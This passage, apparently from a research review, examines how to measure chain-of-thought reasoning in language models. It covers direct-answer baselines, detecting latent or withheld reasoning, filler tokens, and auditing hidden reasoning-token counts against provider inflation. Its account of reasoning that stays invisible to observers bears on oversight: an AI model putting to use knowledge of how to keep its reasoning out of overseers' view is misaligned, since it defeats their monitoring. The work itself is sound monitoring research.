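C − F is the gain over forced answers. The gain over requested answers is only (1 − w)(C − F), which Ariel and colleagues call the corrected gain. The two gains are equal when a model never answers at length (w = 0), but a model that always does (w = 1) appears to gain nothing from reasoning step by step, however much it depends on its written steps.

Qwen4-Max comes close to that second case. It gave long answers 79% of the time on the 398 MATH-500 questions, and step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers. The formula predicts a gain over requested answers of (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. Someone with only the requested answers for comparison would conclude that Qwen4-Max hardly needs to write out its steps.

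The researchers also gave it 100 questions from each test under all the templates. The accuracies below are percentages and the gains are in points, calculated before rounding:

| Test | w | Step by step | Requested | Forced | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 96.3 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 98.9 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
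| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 92.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% (past 64 tokens) | 66.0 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The estimate is good here, but both assumptions behind it are rough. Long requested answers did somewhat worse than step-by-step ones, which makes the true gain larger than the formula predicts. The formula also applies the average gain to questions the model answered briefly. These tend to be easier, and a strong model may gain little on them, which would make the true gain smaller. With Qwen4-Max the two errors may partly cancel.

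Changing the request while keeping the model the same gives better evidence that the written steps matter, because differences in skill or training between models cannot explain a change within a single model. Across four ordinary wordings of the request for the final answer, w shifted by at least 0.2 in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In every one of these models, requested accuracy was higher where w was higher, while forced accuracy stayed flat.

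### What this does to comparisons between models

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 3 perform similarly on GSM8K. When asked for the answer alone, Llama scores 56.4% and Mistral 56.5%. When asked to work step by step, they score 95.1% and 96.8%, gains of 38.8 and 40.4 points.

But Llama wrote long answers 41% of the time, and Mistral almost never did. When forced to answer briefly, Mistral still scored 56.2%, while Llama dropped to 34.5%. Measured from these scores, Llama gains 60.6 points and Mistral 40.6, which reverses the order and puts Llama's gain 20 points higher.

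Among pairs of the 29 open-weight models, switching from one baseline to the other reversed which model gained more in about one pair in five. This happened in 83 of 406 pairs on GSM8K, 84 of 406 on MATH-500, and 68 of 378 on BIG-Bench Hard, where one model dropped out. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4% and 8% of pairs. The order also changed in 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, so the reversals were not all near-ties.

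Correcting the forced-baseline gains makes them better at predicting the order under requested answers. The correction reduces the number of wrongly predicted pairs from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the scoring program accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Many short replies there left out the required box, so strict scoring marked them wrong regardless of their reasoning.

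Some published conclusions also depend on the baseline. Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more from step-by-step prompting. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline and in four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one. However, Sprague and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning helps more on symbolic tasks than on language tasks held under both baselines.

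The baseline also affects whether stronger models appear to gain more. If two models' direct answers on MATH-500 differ in accuracy by 10 points, the stronger model would be expected to gain about 0.3 points more than the weaker one when direct answers are requested, and about 10.7 points more when they are forced. Part of that contrast comes from measuring strength by two different baselines. When the researchers ranked the models on an outside index of capability, gains again rose less steeply with capability under the requested baseline, but on the two mathematics tests the difference between baselines was too small to rule out chance.

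The clearest reversal was in the effect of five-shot prompting, which shows the model five sample questions, here with answers but no working, before the real one. On GSM8K, the samples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the model was asked for the answer alone and raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced.

The lengths explain the contradiction. The models followed the example of five bare answers in a row, and w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Under the requested baseline, they lost the benefit of reasoning they would otherwise have written. They had no such reasoning to lose under the forced baseline, so the small benefit of the samples was visible. Without the lengths, a researcher might have concluded that the samples confused the models.

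The same problem affected a comparison of eight models whose built-in reasoning can be turned on or off. In 11 of the 28 pairs of models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from reasoning on GSM8K. Seven of the eight were Qwen models, and some of them often hit the output limit before finishing (one did so in 42% of its replies), so the figure may not apply more widely.

### What the wrong baseline costs

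Suppose a team can use step-by-step reasoning with only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. It will ask the other models for the answer alone. If the team ranks the models by their gains over forced answers, it will favour some that depend heavily on written steps but would have written them even when asked for the answer alone.

On MATH-500, that choice gained 13.08 fewer points per chosen model than ranking the models by their gains over requested answers. The best possible third gained 56.01 points, so the loss was nearly a quarter of the available gain. The loss was 8.80 points on GSM8K and 2.98 on BIG-Bench Hard. The opposite mistake, choosing by requested answers and then forcing answers in use, lost between 2.42 and 3.00 points on these tests.

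These losses are smaller when step-by-step reasoning doesn't have to be rationed. Ariel and colleagues also tried a rule that gives it to every model whose gain exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 7% to 12% of models, because most models gained far more than 5 points under both. The largest added loss was about 1.6 points per model. A team that only wants to know whether step-by-step reasoning is worth using can therefore be less careful about the baseline than one that has to rank its models.

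Multiplying each forced-baseline gain by 1 − w removes most of the loss on mathematics. The loss, measured against the best possible third, fell from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500 and from 9.8 to 2.4 on GSM8K. A sample of 50 questions is enough to estimate w, since estimates from that many had a correlation of 0.99 with the values from the whole experiment.

If the team doesn't yet know how it will use its models, it can split the direct answers in its trial equally between the two baselines. In 100-question GSM8K trials, the worse of the two possible losses averaged 1.83 points with the split and 2.78 with the better single baseline.

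### How far length can be trusted

Lei and colleagues had objected to length as a measure because a short reply can contain a compact step of reasoning and a long one can be padding. Ariel's team tested both objections by having Claude Opus 5 classify 2,525 requested answers by whether each contained a step towards the answer that the question did not already state. Its labels matched those of two human raters on 84% and 85% of answers, and the raters agreed with each other on 82%.

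The first objection mattered little on these tests, since at most 1% of the answers of 16 tokens or fewer contained a step. The second is serious, because only 44% of long answers on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500 contained one. Most of the long answers without a step just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

Combining those shares with w suggests that the open-weight models reasoned in just over a quarter of their requested answers on the mathematics tests, and in about one in seven on BIG-Bench Hard. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and for some models it is well above the actual rate. For Qwen4-Max it was close to the actual rate, because all 80 of the long answers the judge read contained a reasoning step.

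Reading the replies is therefore better than measuring their length. On GSM8K, the share of answers with a reasoning step accounted for 66% of the variation between models in how far requested accuracy exceeded forced accuracy, compared with 41% for w. Judging the replies cost only $12.64.

The 16-token cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary, and a value of w means little without its cutoff. The average w on GSM8K is 73% with a cutoff of 8 tokens, 43% with 16 and 21% with 64. At 32 tokens, the corrected gain puts 21 GSM8K pairs in the wrong order, fewer than half as many as at 16, but it does slightly worse on MATH-500.

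For an outsider applying this to a commercial model, the number of tokens in the visible text is a better measure than the output total in the usage record, which can include formatting tokens. Those tokens would have made the two-word greeting in the "hello world" example count as a long answer. Replies can also vary between runs. When the researchers sent 20 of the requests to Qwen4-Max twice, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, three requests got one short answer and one long one.

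The correction failed on HotpotQA. Many of the answers there are long names, so a reply can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens increased that share to 60%, but it missed the 87% of replies with a step that were shorter than 64 tokens.

Step-by-step prompting also added little on this test, a median of 0.7 points over forced answers, so small disturbances were enough to reorder the models. The two baselines ordered 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently, and the correction at 16 tokens left 88 pairs in the wrong order.

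A forced answer is supposed to show what the model can do without written steps, but writing the start of the model's reply can change how it answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so it should have been about equally accurate when asked and when forced. Instead, it scored 36.2% when asked and 50.7% when forced.

The 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which almost never answered at length, also did better when forced, by about 10 points on both mathematics tests. It is unclear why a model should improve when someone else opens the answer box. The main result does not depend on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the most affected of the 29 models. Without it, 67 of 378 pairs were still reversed on GSM8K and 69 on MATH-500. For a single model, though, the gap between requested and forced accuracy is not a clean measure of hidden dependence on reasoning.

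### What to report

Ariel and colleagues recommend different baselines for different purposes. A team that will ask its models for the final answer should measure gains against the same request, word for word, because rewording it reversed 13% of the GSM8K pairs. The same rewordings reversed 1% when answers were forced. Forcing is the steadier choice for a researcher who wants to exclude written reasoning from the comparison, if the model's interface allows it.

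Anyone who publishes a claim about which models benefit from reasoning should state how they obtained the direct answers and give each model's w. Researchers can calculate w using only the lengths of replies they already have, and Ariel's team has released a small program that does this and applies the correction. If the 16 unconstrained comparisons had included w, readers could have seen which "direct" answers were likely to contain reasoning.

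## Can reasoning be told from mere wordiness?

The length of an answer can mislead an outsider about whether a model reasoned. A long answer may contain no reasoning, as Ariel and colleagues found, and a model may work something out internally and write only the result.

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the first problem. Its Hidden CoT Detection Score ("CoT" is chain-of-thought) measures whether a model's ordinary replies resemble its step-by-step replies in ways other than length. "Hidden" here refers to that resemblance, not to text that a provider withholds.

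### Comparing an ordinary reply with two extremes

The researchers put each question to a model under three system prompts. One asks it to think step by step and show its reasoning. Another demands a single line with the answer in a box. The neutral one is just "You are a helpful assistant." The score measures whether the neutral reply is closer to the step-by-step reply or to the bare answer, using six features:

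| Feature | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Time per token | the time the reply took, divided by its number of tokens |
| Average entropy | how uncertain the model was about each next token |
| Entropy slope | whether that uncertainty rose or fell during the reply |
| Paraphrase consistency | how often two rewordings of the question get the same answer as the original |
| Sensitivity to distraction | the drop in accuracy when an irrelevant sentence about a neighbour's barking dog comes first |
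| Sensitivity to internal damage | the drop in accuracy when they blank the model's activations at the steps that seem to matter most, compared with another step nearby |

Before writing a token, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability, as after "half of 16 is", and high when many tokens are plausible, as at the start of a sentence.

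Most of these features vary with a reply's length whether or not it contains reasoning, so the researchers adjust for length first. For each model and set of questions, they fit a straight line that predicts a feature from the logarithm of the reply's length, so going from 6 tokens to 60 counts as much as going from 60 to 600. They keep only the part of the feature that the line doesn't predict.

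Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line predicts an average entropy of 0.30 for a neutral 200-token reply and 0.10 for a bare 6-token answer. If the measured values are 0.36 and 0.12, subtracting the predictions leaves 0.06 and 0.02. The gap between the replies shrinks from 0.24 to 0.04 because length accounted for most of it.

The researchers then put all the features on a common scale and treat each reply as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. For each question,

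score = (distance from neutral reply to bare answer) − (distance from neutral reply to step-by-step reply)

With only two features, the juggler question might give these adjusted values:

| Reply | Average entropy | Paraphrase consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Step by step | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The neutral reply is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5 away from the bare answer and √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away from the step-by-step reply, so the score is 2.5 − 0.5 = +2.0. A negative score would mean the neutral reply was more like the bare answer. The researchers average the scores over all questions.

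### Getting a bare answer from a model that keeps reasoning

The study used the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, which differ only in their post-training. Only the Instruct version stops reasoning when told to, because the Thinking version's chat template always opens a reasoning block. The Thinking version therefore gives no real bare answer, and the score would compare its neutral reply with two kinds of step-by-step reply.

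The researchers therefore started the Thinking version's reply themselves, with a finished thought ("Okay, I think I have finished thinking.") and the marker that closes the thinking block. When the prompt also demanded a bare answer, the model now gave one, typically in 6 tokens.

They closed the block in the neutral condition too, so that the two replies would have the same format. This reversed which task scored higher. When they left the neutral reply alone, the score before length adjustment was 2.15 for one-step sums such as 8 × 6 and 1.02 for GSM8K's word problems. With the block closed in both conditions, the scores were 1.17 for the sums and 2.37 for the word problems.

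### What the score picked up

Each score below comes from 50 questions. One-step sums and factual questions ("How many states are in the US?") serve as controls, because they should need no reasoning.

| Questions | Thinking, unadjusted | Thinking, adjusted | Instruct, unadjusted | Instruct, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 2.57 | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.29 |
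| One-step sums | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Factual questions | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The unadjusted score fails the check because the Thinking version scored higher on factual questions than the Instruct version did on word problems. After the adjustment, the GSM8K scores are well above the controls. The researchers repeated everything in Apple's MLX software at lower numerical precision and got 1.80 and 1.45 on GSM8K.

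One control still looks odd, because the adjustment raised the Instruct version's score on one-step sums to 0.58, just enough to be statistically significant. The second system's score was only 0.17, and the 0.58 is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, so chance is a reasonable explanation.

The GSM8K scores stayed positive whichever feature the researchers left out. The two entropy features contributed most. Sensitivity to internal damage contributed almost nothing. On the first system, it was zero or undefined in 1,130 of 1,200 cases and negative in 37 of the other 70.

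### Why the score is weak evidence of hidden reasoning

Singh and colleagues call their results consistent with latent reasoning (reasoning inside the network that never appears as text), but not proof of it. Even this may overstate the case for latent reasoning, because the model also wrote long visible replies under the neutral prompt. On StrategyQA, the Instruct version typically wrote 254 tokens under that prompt and 372 when asked for steps. Anyone could check those replies for reasoning, as the judges did for Lei's and Ariel's teams. The score most likely reflects reasoning that the model wrote out without being asked.

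Accuracy alone supports the same conclusion. On GSM8K, both versions got 38% right under the neutral prompt and 40% when asked for steps, but when asked for only the answer, the Instruct version got 20% and the Thinking version 14%. The 40% is suspiciously low for models released in 2025, since the version of GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested did as well in 2022. The program that extracted the answers may have missed some correct ones. Under the neutral prompt, which doesn't ask for a boxed answer, it often had to take the last number in the reply. Three of the six features depend on those extracted answers.

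The length adjustment could remove too much or too little. If reasoning makes a reply longer, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. The adjustment could remove too little if the effect of length isn't linear, and the StrategyQA data can't show whether it is. Every bare answer there had 5 or 6 tokens, nearly all the neutral replies had more than 100, and no replies fell in between. Varying length directly would be a better test, for example by having the model pad a bare answer to 200 tokens with irrelevant text.

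The evidence also comes almost entirely from two small models in one family. A trial with Google's Gemma-3-4B gave an unadjusted score of 1.54 on GSM8K, but the researchers hadn't recorded reply lengths, so they couldn't adjust the score.

### What an outsider could still measure

An outsider can measure paraphrase consistency and sensitivity to distraction on a commercial model, because both require only questions and replies. By paraphrase consistency alone, the neutral replies on GSM8K were closer to the step-by-step ones for both versions. The distraction test was too weak on the main system to rule out chance. Even the paraphrase result is rough, because the model that wrote the two rewordings produced the same one twice for 69% of the questions across the study.

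An outsider can also time a reply, but the time per token on a commercial service depends on how busy the servers are. Leaving out timing loses little, since the GSM8K scores rose without it. Measuring entropy requires the model's probabilities for each token, which closed services rarely provide in full, and blanking activations requires access to the model itself.

Getting a bare answer may also be difficult, because an outsider can't close the reasoning block unless the API lets developers write the start of a reply. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the APIs for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not allow this.

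### How much a model can work out before it writes anything

A correct answer without visible steps doesn't prove that the model wrote hidden ones, because a model can work through some steps within its layers, the stages of calculation it runs for each token. How many dependent steps it can work through this way depends partly on the number of layers, since each layer can build on the results of the one before. Writing steps down allows a longer chain, because the model starts again from the first layer for each new token and can use what it has already written.

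In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalised this as a theorem and tested it with a puzzle. The model is given a list of rotations and must name an object's final orientation out of 60 possible ones. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't just count how many there are of each kind.

The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind chat models) to solve the puzzle without written steps. Networks with 2 layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110. A 4-layer network that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved puzzles of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the orientations it had written with meaningless text, its accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60.

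Existing models did much worse on the puzzle in words. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the four-rotation puzzles with its full reasoning, and no Qwen3 model solved more than 3% without it. But without reasoning, the models did no better on two easier versions that a single pass can in principle handle, so the limit on layers can't be the whole reason they failed.

He and colleagues also let four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, finish their reasoning on MATH-500 problems. They then replaced the reasoning with meaningless text and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, and Qwen3-32B did best. Qwen4-Max, a newer commercial model, can do far more without steps. It got 84% of Ariel and colleagues' sample of MATH-500 questions right when forced to answer briefly. However, these problems have been public for years,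 and a model may remember some of the answers.

### New sums, answered at once

To avoid that problem, Baherwani and colleagues generated 1,000 new multiplications of two four-digit numbers and 1,000 new nested calculations with five to seven operations on numbers between −99 and 99. They showed each model ten solved examples, told it to answer immediately and, where the API allowed, began its reply with "Answer:".

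They also tried each sum with filler tokens, which are tokens that contain nothing about the problem. In the main comparison, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Nested sums | Nested sums with filler | Multiplication | Multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
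| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 got nearly half of the nested sums right without writing a single step, although each takes at least five operations.

The GPT-5.5 figures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 got almost all of the nested sums right, while GPT-5.2 got less than a quarter. GPT-5.5 may simply be much better at mental arithmetic. But the researchers used the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. Although they asked OpenRouter to disable reasoning, they could not control how each provider ran its model.

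A model's accuracy can differ greatly depending on where it is run. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the multiplications right through OpenRouter and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. On nested sums, it got 18.9% right through OpenRouter and 0.9% on their machines.

Results are also distorted when models reason despite being told not to. The researchers discarded replies with visible reasoning, but models tend to reason on harder problems, so the remaining replies were for easier ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to write out the filler itself, it reasoned in 61% of its replies to the nested sums, and its accuracy on the rest was 67%. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer, it reasoned in fewer than 1% of replies, and its accuracy on the rest was 57%.

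This was not possible with Claude Opus 4.6, which reasoned in about 90% of such replies. Its score on nested sums appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, but the discarded replies probably account for much of that rise.

### Why meaningless tokens can help

The gains from filler are recent. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly, but it also reports successfully training small transformers to use filler.

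Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. This suggests that the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read. Mentioning the filler in the system prompt made no difference.

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues on Qwen3-235B complicates that explanation. Without solved examples, filler raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they stopped the filler positions from using any earlier input, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%, so in that case the benefit can't have come from work on the question at those positions. The extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

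The clearest evidence of real computation comes from two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave them short systems of equations and asked for immediate answers. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Accuracy rose less when the models had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, going from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% for Kimi.

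The researchers then examined the models' activations at the filler positions by converting them into the tokens they most resembled. For tungsten and carbon, the atomic numbers are 74 and 6, and their sum is 80. In DeepSeek, the first number typically appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

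To check whether the model was using this information, the researchers took pairs of questions, such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", that differed only in the fact to look up. They copied the stored results at the filler positions from one question into the other. With 100 dots as filler, the model gave the answer to the question they had copied from in 13% of pairs. In many more pairs, that answer rose sharply in the model's ranking of likely tokens.

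Filler doesn't let a model carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps, because the tokens are fixed in advance and none of them passes a result back to the first layer. He and colleagues describe this as adding width but not depth. The equations fit that description, because the intermediate values appeared in the same order through DeepSeek's layers with and without filler, and the filler only spread them over more positions.

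A model can also produce its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to count before answering the equations, its accuracy rose from 29% to 46% in the replies where it did count. Repeating the question can also work as filler, according to a 2025 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt that Baherwani and colleagues cite. This makes reasoning harder to tell from wordiness. Many of the long answers that Ariel's judge classed as containing no step only restated the question, which may still have helped the model.

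### Combining facts without writing them down

Models can also combine remembered facts in a single pass, though not reliably. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall 86 before it can find radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of these two-step questions right, and Claude Opus 4 got 31%. On three-step questions, Opus 4 got 7% and Gemini got 34% with 300 counting tokens as filler. Without the filler, Gemini got 18%, according to Brauer and colleagues.

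A model that correctly combines two real facts may be recalling the combination from its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. They could therefore do some reasoning without writing it out, but how well they did it depended on how they had learned the facts.

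### A question too long for one pass

An outsider who wants to know whether a model is reasoning in hidden text therefore needs questions the model could not answer in a single pass. The rotation puzzle is a good candidate because the outsider can keep adding rotations and ask only for the final orientation. If the model kept answering correctly with far more rotations than its layers could work through in one pass, it must have written down intermediate results. If those results were not in the reply, they would have to be in text that the provider withheld.

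That point is hard to locate. The theorem by He and colleagues covers puzzles that grow without limit and gives no number of rotations for a particular model. Providers of closed models also don't usually publish how many layers their models have. A wrong answer would be uninformative too, since Qwen3-32B solved only 29% of the eight-rotation puzzles even with its full reasoning.

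## What do token counts show about reasoning that is withheld?

Providers usually report how many tokens of reasoning a commercial model produced, even when they withhold the text, so an outsider seldom needs a rotation puzzle to find out whether there was any hidden reasoning. The provider's software counts the reasoning along with the answer for billing, then removes it before sending the reply.

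If a model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens, all at the same price, according to a reply on its forum in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Developers can cap the number of tokens a model writes, but the cap includes reasoning, so a model that reaches it while still reasoning returns nothing, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, since a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem.

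### Reading a usage record

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce the record that came with an answer from OpenAI's o4-mini to a problem about the speed of a ship:

| Field | Tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| prompt_tokens | 130 | the input |
| completion_tokens | 2,950 | everything the model wrote |
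| reasoning_tokens | 2,624 | the part of the 2,950 that OpenAI withheld |
| total_tokens | 3,080 | input plus everything the model wrote |

The 2,950 tokens already include the reasoning, so adding it would count it twice. The other 326 tokens are the answer and any formatting tokens. OpenAI's newer interface calls the first two fields "input_tokens" and "output_tokens".

Anthropic warns developers that Claude's billed token count will not match the text they see, because it covers the full reasoning and not the summary. The model that reasons never sees the summary, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in Willison's *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*.

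A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to the length of the reasoning itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model gives the capital of France in a six-word sentence, and the summary of its reasoning is more than 70 words long. A reader couldn't tell from that summary whether the model had written 50 reasoning tokens or 500.

Whether Google reports reasoning tokens separately depends on which interface the developer uses. Gemini accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but in *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer* a developer complains that the reply has no field for reasoning tokens. It lists 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, and the missing 142 are presumably reasoning. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, the record for the same model lists 78 reasoning tokens and 21 output tokens, so the output count excludes reasoning there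 too.

Another developer, in *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, reports 758 input tokens, 102 output tokens and a total of 1,725, which leaves 865 unexplained. Anyone who applied OpenAI's rules to these records and subtracted the visible reply from the output count would conclude that Gemini had hardly reasoned. The calculation should start instead from the total minus the input.

A bill can label reasoning tokens differently from the token records. In *Thinking Tokens Counted, but Billed as Non-Thinking*, a developer found 2,000 to 5,000 reasoning tokens in Gemini 2.5 Flash's records, while Google's billing report listed all the output as "non-thinking". When the developer set the reasoning budget to zero, the count fell to zero and the model became "noticeably dumber". That is only an impression, but it suggests that the count reflected actual reasoning. The label affects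 the amount charged only if the two kinds of output have different prices. *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?* quotes a Google price list on which both cost $2.50 per million tokens.

### Two estimates of the withheld part

When a record has no reasoning field, or an outsider wants to check the one it has, there are two simple estimates:

withheld tokens ≈ total output − visible tokens

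withheld tokens ≈ (wait for the first visible word − normal starting delay) × writing speed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the homework helper from the first section answers the juggler question in 28 visible tokens and the record shows 640 output tokens, including reasoning. That leaves 612 withheld tokens. The first word appears after 7 seconds, compared with half a second on requests that need no reasoning. The service writes long visible replies at 90 tokens a second, so the extra 6.5 seconds allow for about 585 tokens, within 5% of the first estimate.

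Formatting tokens are the main source of error in the subtraction. In the "hello world" exchange from the first section, they would make the estimate 18 tokens too high. OpenAI advises developers not to assume a fixed difference, because the number of unseen formatting tokens varies with the model and the kind of reply.

An outsider also needs the right tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to count the visible part. Models split the same text differently, so a count made with another tokenizer is only an estimate. For the juggler reply, an error of 5 tokens hardly matters beside 612. But if a model wrote a 900-token explanation after 60 tokens of reasoning, a 10% error in the visible count would be 90 tokens, more than the reasoning itself.

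The output total may also cover more than one attempt. OpenAI notes that one of its older interfaces can generate several candidate replies, return only some of them and charge for them all. With its current "pro" setting, OpenAI charges for all the model work behind the final answer. If some of that work happens in parallel, a token estimate based on waiting time will be far lower than the number billed.

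Timing has other problems, most of them due to how providers run their servers:

- **Batching.** A server works on many customers' requests together, so each reply slows down when traffic is heavy.
- **Routing.** The provider may send the next request to different hardware, and a reseller may send it to a different company, so the speed can change from one request to the next.
- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text then comes out faster, so the speed of the visible answer may not be the speed of the reasoning.

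The first visible word does not always mark the end of the reasoning, because some OpenAI models can write visible text before they reason and between stretches of reasoning. OpenAI recommends asking the model for a short opening remark when users shouldn't have to wait.

Still, the waiting time is the only figure here that outsiders measure themselves. A 20% gap between the two estimates could easily be due to traffic. If the record showed 6,000 tokens but the wait was long enough for only 600, the provider would need to explain the difference.

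### How much more a reasoning model wrote in 2024

Subtraction works best when the visible answer is very short. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models understand what other people know, using stories with short multiple-choice questions. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the model is asked whether she will pay for the can or report the mould.

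A bare answer label took about 2 tokens. Prompts to reason step by step and consider what each person was aware of raised the average reply to this kind of question to 230 tokens for GPT-4o, 289 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 298 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The reported count for OpenAI's o1-preview was 536 tokens without any such prompt.

The 536 tokens are o1-preview's whole output, including the visible answer and any formatting. But if o1-preview also replied with little more than a label, almost all of those tokens were text that only OpenAI could see. Its accuracy fits that reading, since it got 84.1% of these questions right, closer to GPT-4o's 87.4% with the tailored request for steps than to its 49.5% without steps.

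The count also changed with the question. It averaged 486 tokens when o1-preview was asked whether someone like Mary knew about the problem, and 605 when asked whether her behaviour was reasonable. So the figures give a fair idea of how much o1-preview reasoned and on which questions, but they can't show whether training or an added instruction made it reason.

### When the company that sends the bill does the counting

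Apart from the waiting time, these figures depend on the provider's own token counts, and the provider earns more when those counts are higher. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "token inflation" for increasing the number of hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer.

In naive token inflation, the provider reports more tokens than the model wrote. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning with repeated steps, irrelevant passages or filler, so that it has text to show if anyone checks. Sun and colleagues also treat hidden instructions such as "think as many steps as you can" as inflation. The model then writes every billed token, so a count can be accurate and still inflated.

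Most of the output customers pay for is hidden reasoning. Sun and colleagues measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models. At 25 to 1, overstating the reasoning tokens by 20% would raise the charge for output by about 19%. Wang and colleagues describe a run of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have accounted for more than $12,000 of such a bill.

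### CoIn: checking the count without reading the reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit that reveals only small parts of the hidden reasoning to a trusted third party.

The provider cuts the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It then uses a model chosen by the auditor to compute embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. Each token gets a fingerprint made of its own embedding and that of its block.

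The provider turns each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, and gives the last one to the auditor. With four tokens A, B, C and D, it would combine the hashes for A and B, then those for C and D, and then the two results.

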